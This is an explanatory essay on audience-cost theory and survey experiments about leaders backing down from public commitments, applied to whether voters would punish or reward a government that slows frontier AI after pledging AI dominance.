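# Would voters punish or reward leaders who slow down AI? Public opinion as a reverse audience cost

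## What an audience cost is, and how it could run in reverse

An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home by making a public commitment and then retreating from it, compared with never having made it. Political scientists developed the idea for threats of war. A president who warns a foreign army to withdraw, then does nothing when it stays, may end up less popular than one who said nothing. Leaders who expect that penalty have a reason to carry out their threats, which gives foreign governments a reason to believe them.

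The idea applies to artificial intelligence because governments have made leadership pledges, which are public promises that a country will lead, dominate or hold its own in the most advanced AI. If a government that has made such a pledge later chooses restraint, it retreats in public, and the theory predicts that it will lose support. Restraint here means a decision to slow, pause, cap or forgo the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). But many voters tell pollsters that they want strict rules for AI and even a pause, and they might withdraw support from a leader who keeps the pledge. That loss would be a reverse audience cost, which is the support a leader loses by carrying out a public commitment, compared with retreating from it. A leader can face both costs at the same time.

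### How a public promise binds

The idea behind audience costs predates the term. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Insisting on the lower price won't work if the seller knows the buyer's real limit. However, the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Because the seller can see this, the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to concede.

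Schelling thought that governments often use public opinion the way this buyer uses the bet. Before a negotiation, their representatives make statements meant to stir up "a public opinion that permits no concessions to be made". Both the original position and the outcome must be public, since otherwise nobody can punish a retreat. The tactic is also risky, because the other side may have tied itself to an incompatible position. Schelling added that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator used the tactic deliberately or stumbled into it. It seems quite possible that a politician could stumble into it on AI, by promising to win a race because voters like the promise and finding out later that it is awkward to drop.

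Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, turned the idea into a formal model. At every moment in a crisis, each of two leaders can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more of it the longer the public confrontation has lasted. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is therefore less likely to give in, and the two countries' observable military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. If the confrontation goes on long enough, both leaders can reach a point where they would rather fight than back down. Similarly, a government that has spent years promising victory in AI might press on past the point where its own officials would like to slow down.

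Some evidence from real disputes suggests that audience costs make it harder for leaders to back down. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted a repeated game of escalation to monthly records of military disputes from 1993 to 2007. When they raised one country's audience cost in the fitted model, that country stood firm more often in 78% of the pairings. The result depends on the structure of the game, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

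It is less obvious why voters should want to punish a retreat. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz objected in 1999 that bluffing is sometimes the best strategy, so sensible voters have no clear reason to remove a leader who gets caught at it. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) answer him in *The accountability of politicians in international crises* by modelling the best rule citizens could follow for keeping or dismissing a leader. In the model, a leader with private information about the chance of winning a war decides whether to start a crisis, and the foreign country then offers a settlement or fights. Although nobody in the model values consistency for its own sake, citizens do best if a leader who starts a crisis and then settles is always less likely to stay in office than one who never started a crisis, because the penalty discourages leaders from starting crises when their chance of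 winning a war is low.

When Ashworth and Ramsay compare a leader who settles with one who goes on to fight, their answer is less firm and depends on the total costs of war. If those costs are low, citizens should reward settling over fighting, because leaders may bear only part of a war's cost and so be too willing to fight. If the costs are high, citizens should reward fighting over settling, because a leader who would suffer at home for settling can hold out for a better offer, and the crisis ends in peace. Ashworth and Ramsay note that scholars often use "audience cost" for both comparisons. The distinction matters a good deal for AI because a leader who has already made a pledge has to choose between retreating and carrying on.

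### The American pledge

One example of a leadership pledge is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening quotation, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three senior officials signed the introduction, which describes a race for global dominance that the United States and its allies must win. The first chapter opens with the demand that America have the most powerful AI systems in the world. The White House's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, comes closest to an outright promise with the line "Under President Trump, our Nation will win". The language also spread to Congress, where the House Science Committee (2026) in January 2026 described the plan's purpose as advancing "American dominance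 in AI" while preparing a hearing on how agencies were carrying it out.

This probably constrains leaders less than it sounds. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) ran a survey experiment that gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario, so that they could trace differences in the answers to the wording. Presidents lost less approval by abandoning a vague threat than by abandoning a specific one. The paper illustrates the difference with two real statements. George H. W. Bush declared that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", but didn't say what he would do about it. John F. Kennedy said on television during the Cuban missile crisis that the United States would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, and anyone could have checked whether it did.

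"Dominance" is vague, like Bush's phrase, because the White House attached no date or measure to it. A president who capped the training of new models could keep claiming dominance as long as American systems stayed ahead of Chinese ones, and could point to the same plan's calls for vigilance about emerging risks and government testing of frontier models. The line about having the most powerful systems is easier to check, because a pause that let a rival overtake the United States would visibly break it.

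Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that in military disputes, leaders of countries with an interstate rival faced lower audience costs for backing down, perhaps because voters give them some leeway. This is the opposite of what one might expect from rivalry with China, and no one knows whether it carries over to a technological race.

### Four approval figures

To work out whether a pledge would stop a leader from slowing down AI, we need four approval ratings, one for each combination of whether the leader pledged and whether the leader then continued or slowed down. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

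| Approval, % (invented) | Leader continues | Leader restrains |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 40 | 52 |
| Pledge | 42 | 46 |

Let P be the gain from restraint for a leader who never made a pledge, or 52 − 40 = 12 points. Let C be the ordinary audience cost, the gap between restraint without a pledge and restraint after one, or 52 − 46 = 6 points. Let B be the credit for pledging and then continuing, compared with continuing without a pledge, or 42 − 40 = 2 points.

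A leader who has made the pledge can only choose within the bottom row. Retreat brings 52 − C, and carrying on brings 40 + B, so the net gain from retreat is

(52 − C) − (40 + B) = P − C − B = 12 − 6 − 2 = 4.

Whenever P − C − B is above zero, a leader who carries on faces a reverse audience cost of that size. In the example, voters punish the broken promise by six points, but retreating is still more popular than carrying on by four. Even solid evidence that voters dislike broken promises bears only on C, so it can't settle whether a promise would keep a leader from slowing down.

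The sum C + B measures how much the pledge discourages restraint. Here the pledge cuts the reward for restraint from 12 points to 4. If retreating lost the leader 11 points instead of 6, the leader would stand at 41 after retreating and 42 after carrying on, so the pledge would bind. If voters preferred to continue, P would be negative, and a reverse cost could arise only if the pledge were unpopular enough to push C or B well below zero. A leader who has made the pledge cannot reach 52, the highest figure in the table, so a leader who foresaw a slowdown would do better not to make it.

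B is the hardest of these quantities to guess. Friedman (2022), in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, argues that presidents and candidates can use hawkish foreign policies to look like strong leaders, and that this can draw them into positions more hawkish than voters want. If a promise to beat China at AI works the same way, B could be well above 2 even among people who would prefer a slower pace. A leader who continues without promising anything may also look strong, so some of the effect might show up in P instead.

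Research on military crises is not much help with B because of how it sets up the leader's choice. In the standard crisis game, which Trager and Vavreck use, a leader either stays out or makes a threat, and after a threat either fights or backs down. No leader fights without threatening first, so no outcome in the game corresponds to the top-left figure in the table. AI companies go on building whether or not a president has promised anything. Because continuing is the default and restraint takes a decision, applying results from one field to the other requires some care.

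"Reverse audience cost" is not an established term in political science, and applying it to AI is an extension of the theory, not one of its findings. The ideas behind it are familiar under other names. Ashworth and Ramsay define a rule that "punishes backing down relative to fighting", and a leader faces a reverse audience cost when voters follow the opposite rule. They also cite an experimental study by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) that separated an inconsistency cost, for going back on one's word, from a belligerence cost, for getting into a conflict at all. The belligerence cost is the closer of the two to a reverse audience cost, and in the terms used for AI it would be part of P.

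Experimental results differ on whether the public punishes or rewards leaders for backing down. Trager and Vavreck found that audience costs can grow so large that a president does better to fight a losing war than to back down. In *Trade Rage*, an experiment on tariff threats, Americans rated the president lower for making the threat but generally supported backing away from it.

### When opinion can bind a leader

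Approval ratings are not votes, and public opinion can push a leader towards restraint only under fairly demanding conditions. One is that people prefer restraint strongly enough for P to outweigh C and B combined. Majority support for a pause in a poll doesn't establish this, because the poll question is about a policy, whereas P is about how people judge a leader who adopts it. Ashworth and Ramsay warn that a sensible rule for rewarding leaders need not match what citizens want on war and peace.

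People also have to care enough to vote on it. Salience, meaning how much an issue affects a person's vote rather than which side they take, varies a great deal between issues. Gibler and Hutchison (2011), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, argue that territory is unusually salient and that democracies seldom have territorial disputes, which lets their leaders choose the crises in which they risk their reputations. Even war may affect votes less than one would expect. Trager and Vavreck cite a 2004 study by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in office longer after winning a war than after losing one. That may be because leaders avoid the wars that would hurt them, or because international crises hardly affect elections. If the second explanation is right, a four-point gap over AI policy looks like a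 weak constraint.

Voters also have to notice what the leader did. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on effective and independent media, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that a free press can strongly increase them. A war is hard to miss, but reporters have much less to find when a government quietly asks a company to delay a training run, or quietly declines to ask. This low visibility protects both leaders who break a pledge and leaders who keep one against the public's wishes.

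Finally, voters need an alternative. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that audience costs depend partly on whether domestic groups can coordinate against a leader, and that some autocracies meet this requirement because elites around the leader can punish them. Elections let democratic voters coordinate, but only if a candidate offers the other policy. Where both main candidates promise to win the AI race, a voter who wants a slowdown can stay at home or back a challenger in a primary, and either candidate can ignore the four points.

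## Experiments on leaders who back down from a public commitment

Most of what political scientists know about the size of audience costs comes from surveys in which people read a short scenario about a president and say whether they approve. Usually, the president threatens an invader and then does nothing. That scenario is a poor match for a promise to win the AI race, which many people may not want the government to keep. A few experiments test unpopular commitments, and in those the penalty for backing down tends to shrink or disappear.

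### Empty threats of war

Tomz (2007) ran the first direct test in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invader back but sent no troops. Levy, McKoy and colleagues report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that approval was 16 points lower after the empty threat, and 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's inconsistency. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and strength, and the American interests at stake. The drop in approval appeared across a wide range of these conditions. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and especially clear among politically active citizens.

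The United States stays out of the war in both of these versions, so neither shows a president who carries out the threat, and the 16 points measure only C in the four-figure comparison.

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, attribute part of the drop to the belligerence cost, because some people dislike the threat itself, whatever comes next. To separate this from the inconsistency cost, a researcher needs at least three groups, who read about a president who stays out, one who threatens and fights, and one who threatens and backs down. Kertzer and Brutger's experiment includes a president who uses force after a threat, though none who uses it without one. If S, F and D are the three approval ratings in that order, then

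S − D = (S − F) + (F − D).

S − D is the ordinary audience cost. S − F is the belligerence cost. F − D is the inconsistency cost, which compares two presidents who made the same threat and differ only in whether they carried it out.

The invented figures for AI were 52% for restraint without a pledge, 42% for pledging and continuing, and 46% for pledging and retreating. These figures give an audience cost of 6 points, made up of a belligerence cost of 10 and an inconsistency cost of −4. The negative inconsistency cost means that the public rewards retreat, and its size, 4 points, is the reverse audience cost. In the earlier notation, F − D is C + B − P.

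"Inconsistency cost" is a slightly misleading name, because F − D also reflects people's views about the war. For someone who hates war and doesn't mind broken promises, it would be negative. F − D still works for predicting what a leader will do, since a leader who has made the threat has to choose between the two outcomes it compares. But a large F − D doesn't prove that people value consistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about consistency, and that how much they care depends a good deal on who the leader's supporters are. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, cites their finding that liberals are less likely than conservatives to care about consistency.

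When the threat is to defend a country under attack, F − D has usually been large and positive. In a 2006 experiment by Trager and Vavreck, 10,400 people read that a foreign government had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour, which it later invaded. A president who stayed out got 40% approval if he had made no threat, 25% if he had said that the United States would not tolerate an invasion, and 16% if he had promised military protection. Their second experiment, with 2,500 people during the 2008 presidential campaign, added a year-long war that killed over 4,000 American troops. Approval was 55% if the war succeeded, 40% if it failed, and 24% if the president backed down. F − D was therefore 31 points for a victory and 16 for a defeat.

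Trager and Vavreck point out that on the eve of a war, people may tell pollsters that they prefer peace and still think less of a president who keeps the peace by abandoning a threat. Similarly, people who tell pollsters that they favour an AI pause may still think less of a leader who backs down from a public commitment to bring one about.

Levy and colleagues measured the remaining figure, approval for a president who uses force without having threatened it. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used a story close to Tomz's and did not specify the consequences of the president's decision.

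| Approval, % | President uses force | President does not |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 41 | 51 |
| Threatened force | 53 | 29 |

Here P is 10, C is 22 and B is 12, so the net gain from backing down is 10 − 22 − 12 = −24 points, and the threat binds. The presidents in the top row had promised to stay out, so the one who then used force also broke a promise. That probably lowered the 41 and made both P and B look bigger than they would be for a leader who had said nothing. It doesn't affect the 24-point penalty, which comes entirely from the bottom row.

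If people cared only about consistency, breaking a promise to stay out would carry the same audience cost as dropping a threat. In this experiment, the audience cost was 12 points for the broken promise and 22 for the dropped threat. Levy and colleagues suggest this may be because people hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication with new respondents in July and August 2021, also found an audience cost for dropping a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. By analogy, voters might punish a leader who promises caution on AI and then races ahead less than one who does the reverse.

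### Retreats with a reason

In all these stories the president backs down without saying why. *When Backing Down is the Right Decision* (Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 2012) tested what happens when the president gives a reason. An unexplained retreat raised disapproval by about 22 points compared with staying out from the start. When the president cited new information, approval was 39%, compared with 33% for staying out. The six-point difference could be chance, but the president was no longer penalized for backing down.

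Levy and colleagues borrowed the same explanation. They told 378 of their respondents that new information showed involvement was not in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Approval for backing down rose from 29% without an explanation to 65% with it, higher than approval for staying out (51%) or carrying out the threat (53%). Backing down therefore went from 24 points less popular than carrying out the threat to 12 points more popular, a reverse audience cost. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the audience cost by itself, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more.

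I would not conclude from this that any excuse will do.

Trager and Vavreck also had some of their presidents explain the retreat by saying that force was not in American interests at the time and that they would use diplomacy to make the invader withdraw. This explanation did not change the audience cost, perhaps because it contained nothing new, whereas the other presidents could point to something they had learned since making the threat. If so, a president who slows down AI after an alarming test result or an accident would fare much better than one who simply announces a change of mind.

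New information might work by making the president look competent. Nomikos, describing experiments he ran with Nicholas Sambanis, argues that people mostly judge whether a leader can get the result they want or expect. In one test, Americans disapproved of a retreat even when the leader was a named foreigner rather than their own president. They should have no reason to do so if they punish empty threats to protect their own country's reputation. In another test, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. But when Levy and colleagues asked follow-up questions, worries about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained much of the punishment, and judgments of competence explained less.

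The disagreement matters because if people mainly punish incompetence, a pledge to dominate AI hardly constrains a president, who only has to persuade them that slowing down is sensible. If they worry about whether the country keeps its word, a good reason may not be enough, although it is unclear which foreign government would feel let down by an American decision not to dominate AI.

### Commitments that people dislike

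*Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* reports an experiment that varied how much people wanted the promised policy. In December 2011, 657 American adults read that Kazakhstan had invaded Uzbekistan. Half read that the invasion was a severe threat to US national security, and the other half read that it was no threat. The president then committed to sanctions or to sending troops, and either followed through or didn't. Respondents rated the president from 0 to 10, once after the commitment and again at the end.

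When national security was not at stake, people liked the promise of sanctions (7.0) much more than the promise of troops (5.2). Similarly, they rated a president who dropped the sanctions much lower than one who imposed them (4.02 against 7.13), but rated a president who dropped the military threat about the same as one who carried it out (5.12 against 4.99). When security was at stake, they also rated a president who dropped the threat of troops much lower than one who followed through (4.52 against 7.10).

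So backing down from an unpopular threat didn't hurt the president's average rating, but it didn't clearly help either, since a gap of 0.13 is far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Respondents were also split after the president dropped the military threat in the harmless crisis, with 44% lowering their rating and 41% raising it. An AI slowdown could divide people in the same way, and its electoral effect would then depend on which side cared more.

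*Trade Rage* comes closer to a real reverse audience cost. Don Casler and Richard Clark ran its experiments in January and April 2019, about a year into the US-China trade war. Respondents read about a president facing a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country. The president left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them but backed down, or threatened to raise them and did. Casler and Clark expected people to care more about prices than about the president's reputation, because citizens on average lose from higher tariffs.

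People thought less of the president for making the threat and for carrying it out, and Casler and Clark suggest that carrying it out may have separately lowered their opinion. In Kertzer and Brutger's terms, the belligerence cost was positive and the inconsistency cost was around zero or negative. The invented AI figures show roughly the same pattern.

Casler and Clark looked for the reason in respondents' ratings and written answers, and both suggested that people were wary of paying for the tariffs. They found no evidence that workers in industries competing with imports, who might gain from tariffs, were keener on them. But they add that this explanation depends on people connecting the policy with their own welfare. Research on trade shows that people often don't, but these experiments took place when tariffs were constantly in the news.

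The comparison with tariff threats probably makes a reverse audience cost look more likely for AI than it is. A president who drops a tariff threat leaves prices where they were, so the public loses almost nothing. Halting the development of frontier AI would deprive the public of future products and perhaps a lead over China, to avoid harms that people may find hard to picture. The closest equivalent of a tariff would be an AI policy that does visible harm, such as raising electricity prices or eliminating jobs.

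Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked whether people with firm views on a policy care that it breaks a promise. An earlier draft, Chaudoin (2012), describes the experiment in detail. About 3,500 people, again from Mechanical Turk, read about Arena Inc., a fictional American maker of metal brackets that was losing customers to a cheaper European rival. In every version the president restricted imports to protect Arena, but the argument against the restrictions varied. Some respondents read that the restrictions would break free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. Others read that they would eliminate jobs at American construction companies, or that they would have unspecified bad consequences. A final group read no counter-argument.

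With no counter-argument, 68.8% approved of the president. The warning about construction jobs barely changed this (67.5%), and the vague warning lowered it to 64.5%, which could be chance. News of the broken agreement lowered it to 58.0%. That drop looks like weaker evidence that people value consistency once respondents are divided by their views on free trade.

| View of free trade | Approval with no counter-argument, % | Approval when told of the broken agreement, % | Change, points |
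|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6 | 52.4 | −5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5 | 59.5 | −14.0 |
| Against | 95.2 | 88.9 | −6.3 |

Among people who had an opinion, the change was small and not statistically significant. People's views on trade mattered much more, explaining about eleven times as much of the variation in approval as the counter-argument they had read. When no broken agreement was mentioned, opponents of free trade were already 37.6 points more likely than its supporters to approve.

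These subgroup results are weaker than they look. The 14-point drop among people with no opinion just misses the usual threshold for significance. A rough calculation from the draft's p-values shows that the difference between that drop and the 5.2-point drop among free traders could easily be due to chance. People with no opinion also reacted by 7.6 points to the vague warning, so some of them may just have been responding to hearing any criticism.

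Chaudoin then tried to create firm opinions instead of measuring them. In July 2012, half of a new group answered leading questions about unemployment and foreign competition before reading the story. News of the broken agreement lowered the president's approval by only 2.4 points in that half, compared with about 10 points in the other. This supports the original finding, but it isn't clear how the questions affected people. The questions should have increased support for import restrictions, yet approval with no counter-argument was lower among those who answered them (65.8% against 70.2%).

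Another follow-up, with about 500 people, tested three reasons for disliking a broken agreement. Respondents read that the president would be going back on the country's word, that Europe would retaliate, or that a court would find the restrictions illegal. Each version lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, though the effect of going back on the country's word narrowly missed statistical significance. Breaking a pledge to lead in AI would not bring foreign retaliation or a court ruling, so the remaining reasons to dislike it would be the broken word and the fear of falling behind.

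If Chaudoin's main result carries over, the backlash against breaking an AI pledge would come mostly from people who have not made up their minds about AI. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling (2012) found a similar pattern in domestic policy, in experiments on candidates who changed their positions on taxes and abortion. Voters who thought the issue important minded the change less and cared more about the candidate's final position. A public argument that hardened opinions about AI might therefore make the pledge less binding, even if nobody switched sides.

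Climate targets are a closer match in form, since they are public promises about domestic policy. *Do Pledges Bind?* (Casler, Clark and Zucker 2024) reports three experiments on them in the United States. One was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between candidates whose traits and positions vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature matters. A candidate's position on the American climate commitment was among the strongest predictors of the choice, both in general elections and in Democratic primaries. In a second experiment, respondents disapproved of a president whose policies fell short of the target, particularly when other countries were meeting theirs. Republicans disapproved too, but in the conjoint experiment this did not change which candidate they chose.

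In the third experiment, Casler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the policy. Everyone read that the president's policies were generally good for the climate, and one group also read that the policies were likely to help the United States meet its goals. That group approved more of the president, which the researchers take as a sign that people value meeting the commitment for its own sake. That may be true, but the extra sentence also suggests that the policies work, which even someone who had never heard of the commitment would welcome. An experiment on AI would have the same problem, because telling people that a slowdown breaks a promise to lead also tells them that the country may stop leading.

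### Do these costs exist outside surveys?

Some historians and political scientists doubt that audience costs matter much to real leaders. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argued that leaders avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined a series of great-power crises and also found little sign that audience costs were decisive. Both studies discuss the Cuban missile crisis. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, summarise the evidence as suggesting that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics, or did not understand what Kennedy stood to lose by backing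 down.

The standard reply is that the largest audience costs rarely appear in the historical record, because a leader who expects severe punishment for breaking a promise will either keep it or never make it. The broken promises that historians can study are therefore mostly ones that leaders expected to get away with. Kenneth Schultz described this selection problem in 2001. Takei and colleagues add that an opponent who sees that a leader can't back down may concede before a crisis starts. Survey experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides which leaders back down.

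This reply seems good but incomplete. It explains why few leaders lose office over empty threats. It also makes one of Snyder and Borghard's findings count in favor of audience costs, because leaders would avoid clear commitments if voters punished them for breaking them. It works less well against evidence from private deliberations. A leader who holds back from a threat for fear of voters has good reason to tell advisers, and some record of this should survive in the archives. The reply also doesn't answer the argument, supported by Chaudoin's experiment, that people care more about substance than consistency.

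Selection would also distort any record of broken AI pledges. Presidents who think they may later want a slowdown will keep their promises vague, and those who do back down will tend to wait for a good excuse. If voters didn't punish one of these presidents, we would learn little about how much support a president would lose by backing down abruptly and without explanation.

Takei and colleagues also tested whether people in a threatened country notice the other side's audience costs. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country in a dispute over a US military base. When its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, respondents put that leader's approval at home 28.6 points lower than when the leader had made no threat. The result was similar for democracies and dictatorships. Respondents therefore seem to expect publics to punish empty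 threats. If politicians expect the same, a president might hesitate to drop an AI pledge even if voters would punish the reversal only slightly.

A weakness of these experiments is that every respondent learns what the president promised and what the president did. Guisinger (2019), in *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, notes that protectionist politicians who broke their promises used to face little punishment at elections, arguably because the media and politicians paid little attention to the North American Free Trade Agreement once it had passed. More attention might not change this, because Guisinger argues that trade has become so partisan that people take their views on it from their party, which makes it harder for them to hold a president to account. The approval gaps in survey experiments are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the real effect than to a forecast of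 it.

### What an experiment on an AI pledge would need

None of the experiments above involves AI or any other technology in which a government has promised to lead. Their strengths and weaknesses suggest how to design one that does.

The core experiment would have four groups, one for each approval figure. Everyone would read that American companies want to train AI systems far more capable than today's and need the president's permission. Half would also read that the president had repeatedly promised that the United States would have the most powerful AI in the world. The other half would read nothing about a promise, which avoids the complication in Levy and colleagues' top row, where the presidents had promised the opposite. The president would then either let the companies go ahead or stop them for a year, and respondents would say whether they approved.

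Requiring permission makes both choices visible decisions, so that people don't judge one president for acting and the other for doing nothing. But it is unrealistic, since continuing is normally the default. A second version could drop the requirement to test whether the results change. Both versions should include the same description of what China is doing for every group, because respondents will otherwise make their own assumptions. They should leave out what happens afterwards, so that approval doesn't partly reflect an outcome that no president could have known about.

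With the invented figures, the reverse audience cost is only 4 points. The experiment would need about 2,400 people per group, or nearly 10,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Levy and colleagues had about 370 people per group, which is enough to detect gaps of around ten points. Trager and Vavreck's first experiment had 10,400 people, so a sample of nearly 10,000 is feasible.

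Further groups could test factors that changed the results in other experiments. One group could read a vague promise of "dominance" and another a specific one, such as never allowing a foreign system to overtake the best American one. The president could retreat without explanation in some versions of the story and cite a new safety test in others. Since people with no opinion may react to any criticism, some respondents should read an equally long complaint about the president that is unrelated to a broken promise. To find out whether the audience cost comes mainly from undecided respondents, the researchers should ask people for their views on AI some weeks beforehand. Chaudoin asked about trade only after people had read the story, which might already have influenced their answers.

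Measuring approval alone wouldn't show whether anyone would change their vote. A conjoint experiment could help by asking people to choose between candidates who differ on AI as well as on taxes, immigration, abortion and party. The candidates could include a president who kept the pledge, a president who dropped it, and a challenger who never made it.

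## Experiments on which leaders can choose restraint, and who must endorse it

In most experiments on empty threats, the president has no name or reputation, and no senator or general comments on the decision. Real voters know more, and they may forgive one president for a retreat they would hold against another. An old saying holds that only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, so voters had little reason to see his opening to Beijing in 1972 as softness. Perhaps a president who has promised to win the AI race would lose less public support by slowing AI development than one who had doubts all along.

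### Hawks and doves

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested the saying with survey experiments. In April and May 2017, 1,200 American adults read about a President Richards facing tensions with China in 2027. The experiment randomly varied his party and whether he was described as a hawk, who favours confrontation with rivals, or a dove, who favours compromise. Richards then either removed American troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, or changed nothing.

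The gesture raised disapproval by 35 points for the dove and 12 for the hawk, according to a summary that Mattes and Weeks (2018) wrote for general readers. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both lost support, and the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the dove still lost support but the hawk gained it. This was the only case in the experiment where a peaceful gesture made the president more popular.

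President Richards had made no promise about the Arctic, so these numbers are evidence about P, the gain from restraint for a leader who never made a pledge. Before people knew the outcome, P was negative even for the hawk. A reputation for toughness made the policy less unpopular, but the policy became popular only when people learned that it had succeeded.

If voters mainly punished inconsistency, the hawk should have suffered more, because he was acting out of character. Mattes and Weeks found that he suffered less because respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and because they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. By the same reasoning, a leadership pledge could affect voters' reaction to a later AI slowdown in two opposite ways. They might resent the broken promise, but they might also infer that this president would not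 slow down without a good reason. The second effect would shrink C, the ordinary audience cost, and might even make it negative. The Arctic experiment can't show which effect is larger, because its hawk departed from a general attitude, which is easier than breaking a promise.

The foreign leader's reputation matters too. Mattes and Weeks surveyed another 1,455 people in November 2019 and described the results in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). Respondents disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not trust the other country to keep its side of the bargain. An American president who signed an AI agreement with China could therefore lose support if voters saw the Chinese leader as a hawk.

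Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less about the world than their leaders do, so they look for clues about whether a deal is wise, and a hawk's support is a good clue. In some autocracies, the officials who can remove the leader are usually well informed and don't need this clue. Goldfien therefore expects doves to be better placed to make peace in autocracies, and points to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose eagerness for a deal made him an attractive partner for Ronald Reagan. Informed officials in Washington presumably don't need the clue either, so a president's tough reputation may reassure voters about an AI limit without impressing security officials who have read the same intelligence.

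### The price of an endorsement

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, think a dove could also have gone to China, but "his ticket would have been more expensive". They study arms control treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Their evidence comes from a formal model and four treaties, with no survey experiment.

In the model, military spending leaves less money for everything else, but it wins the country a larger share of some international prize. Let m be the share of its resources that the United States spends on arms, f the rival's share, and g the value that a particular politician places on the prize. The politician's payoff is

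(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f).

Hawks have a high g. Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. The payoffs below use invented values of g, 0.8 for a hawk and 0.45 for a dove.

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

A hawkish leader signs an arms treaty only if they expect the rival to comply. A dovish leader prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because they wanted to spend less on arms anyway. A senator who is unsure whether the rival is trustworthy therefore learns a lot about that from a hawk's signature but nothing from a dove's.

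A dovish president can get around this through an endorser, a legislator who knows as much as the president does and whom colleagues trust. The endorser is often more hawkish than those colleagues and can ask for a concession in return. The endorsement is still informative because the endorser would demand a larger concession to support a treaty that the rival was going to break, so other senators can infer from the concession's size that the cuts are safe. This concession is called the ratification premium, and it is usually an increase in military spending that the treaty doesn't cover.

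Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties with Moscow. In each pair a Republican signed one and a Democrat the other.

| Treaty | President | Main concessions at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements (1972) | Nixon | A new submarine and bomber | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter | A defence increase of about 4% instead of 3% | None; Carter withdrew it |
| SORT (2002) | George W. Bush | Hardly any | No votes against |
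| New START (2010) | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

Nixon's concessions went mostly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, and his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been determined to take those steps anyway. Jimmy Carter had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs and then Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator with a reputation for military expertise. Another senator told a reporter that the subject "hurts your head" and that most of his colleagues looked for somebody they could trust. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5% in real terms. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, after which the treaty had no chance of ratification.

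Barack Obama offered $80 billion when he submitted New START and added $4.1 billion after the Republicans made large gains in the 2010 elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator whose support he wanted, withdrew it anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won over another Republican, Bob Corker.

Four treaties are thin evidence for a general rule, and the pairs differ in more than the president's party. SALT II was broader than SALT I, and Russia invaded Georgia between SORT and New START. Also, in the model, a senator who only wants to deny the president a victory behaves the same as a more hawkish senator, so it is hard to tell how much of the $85 billion Obama paid because he was a dove and how much because he was a Democrat.

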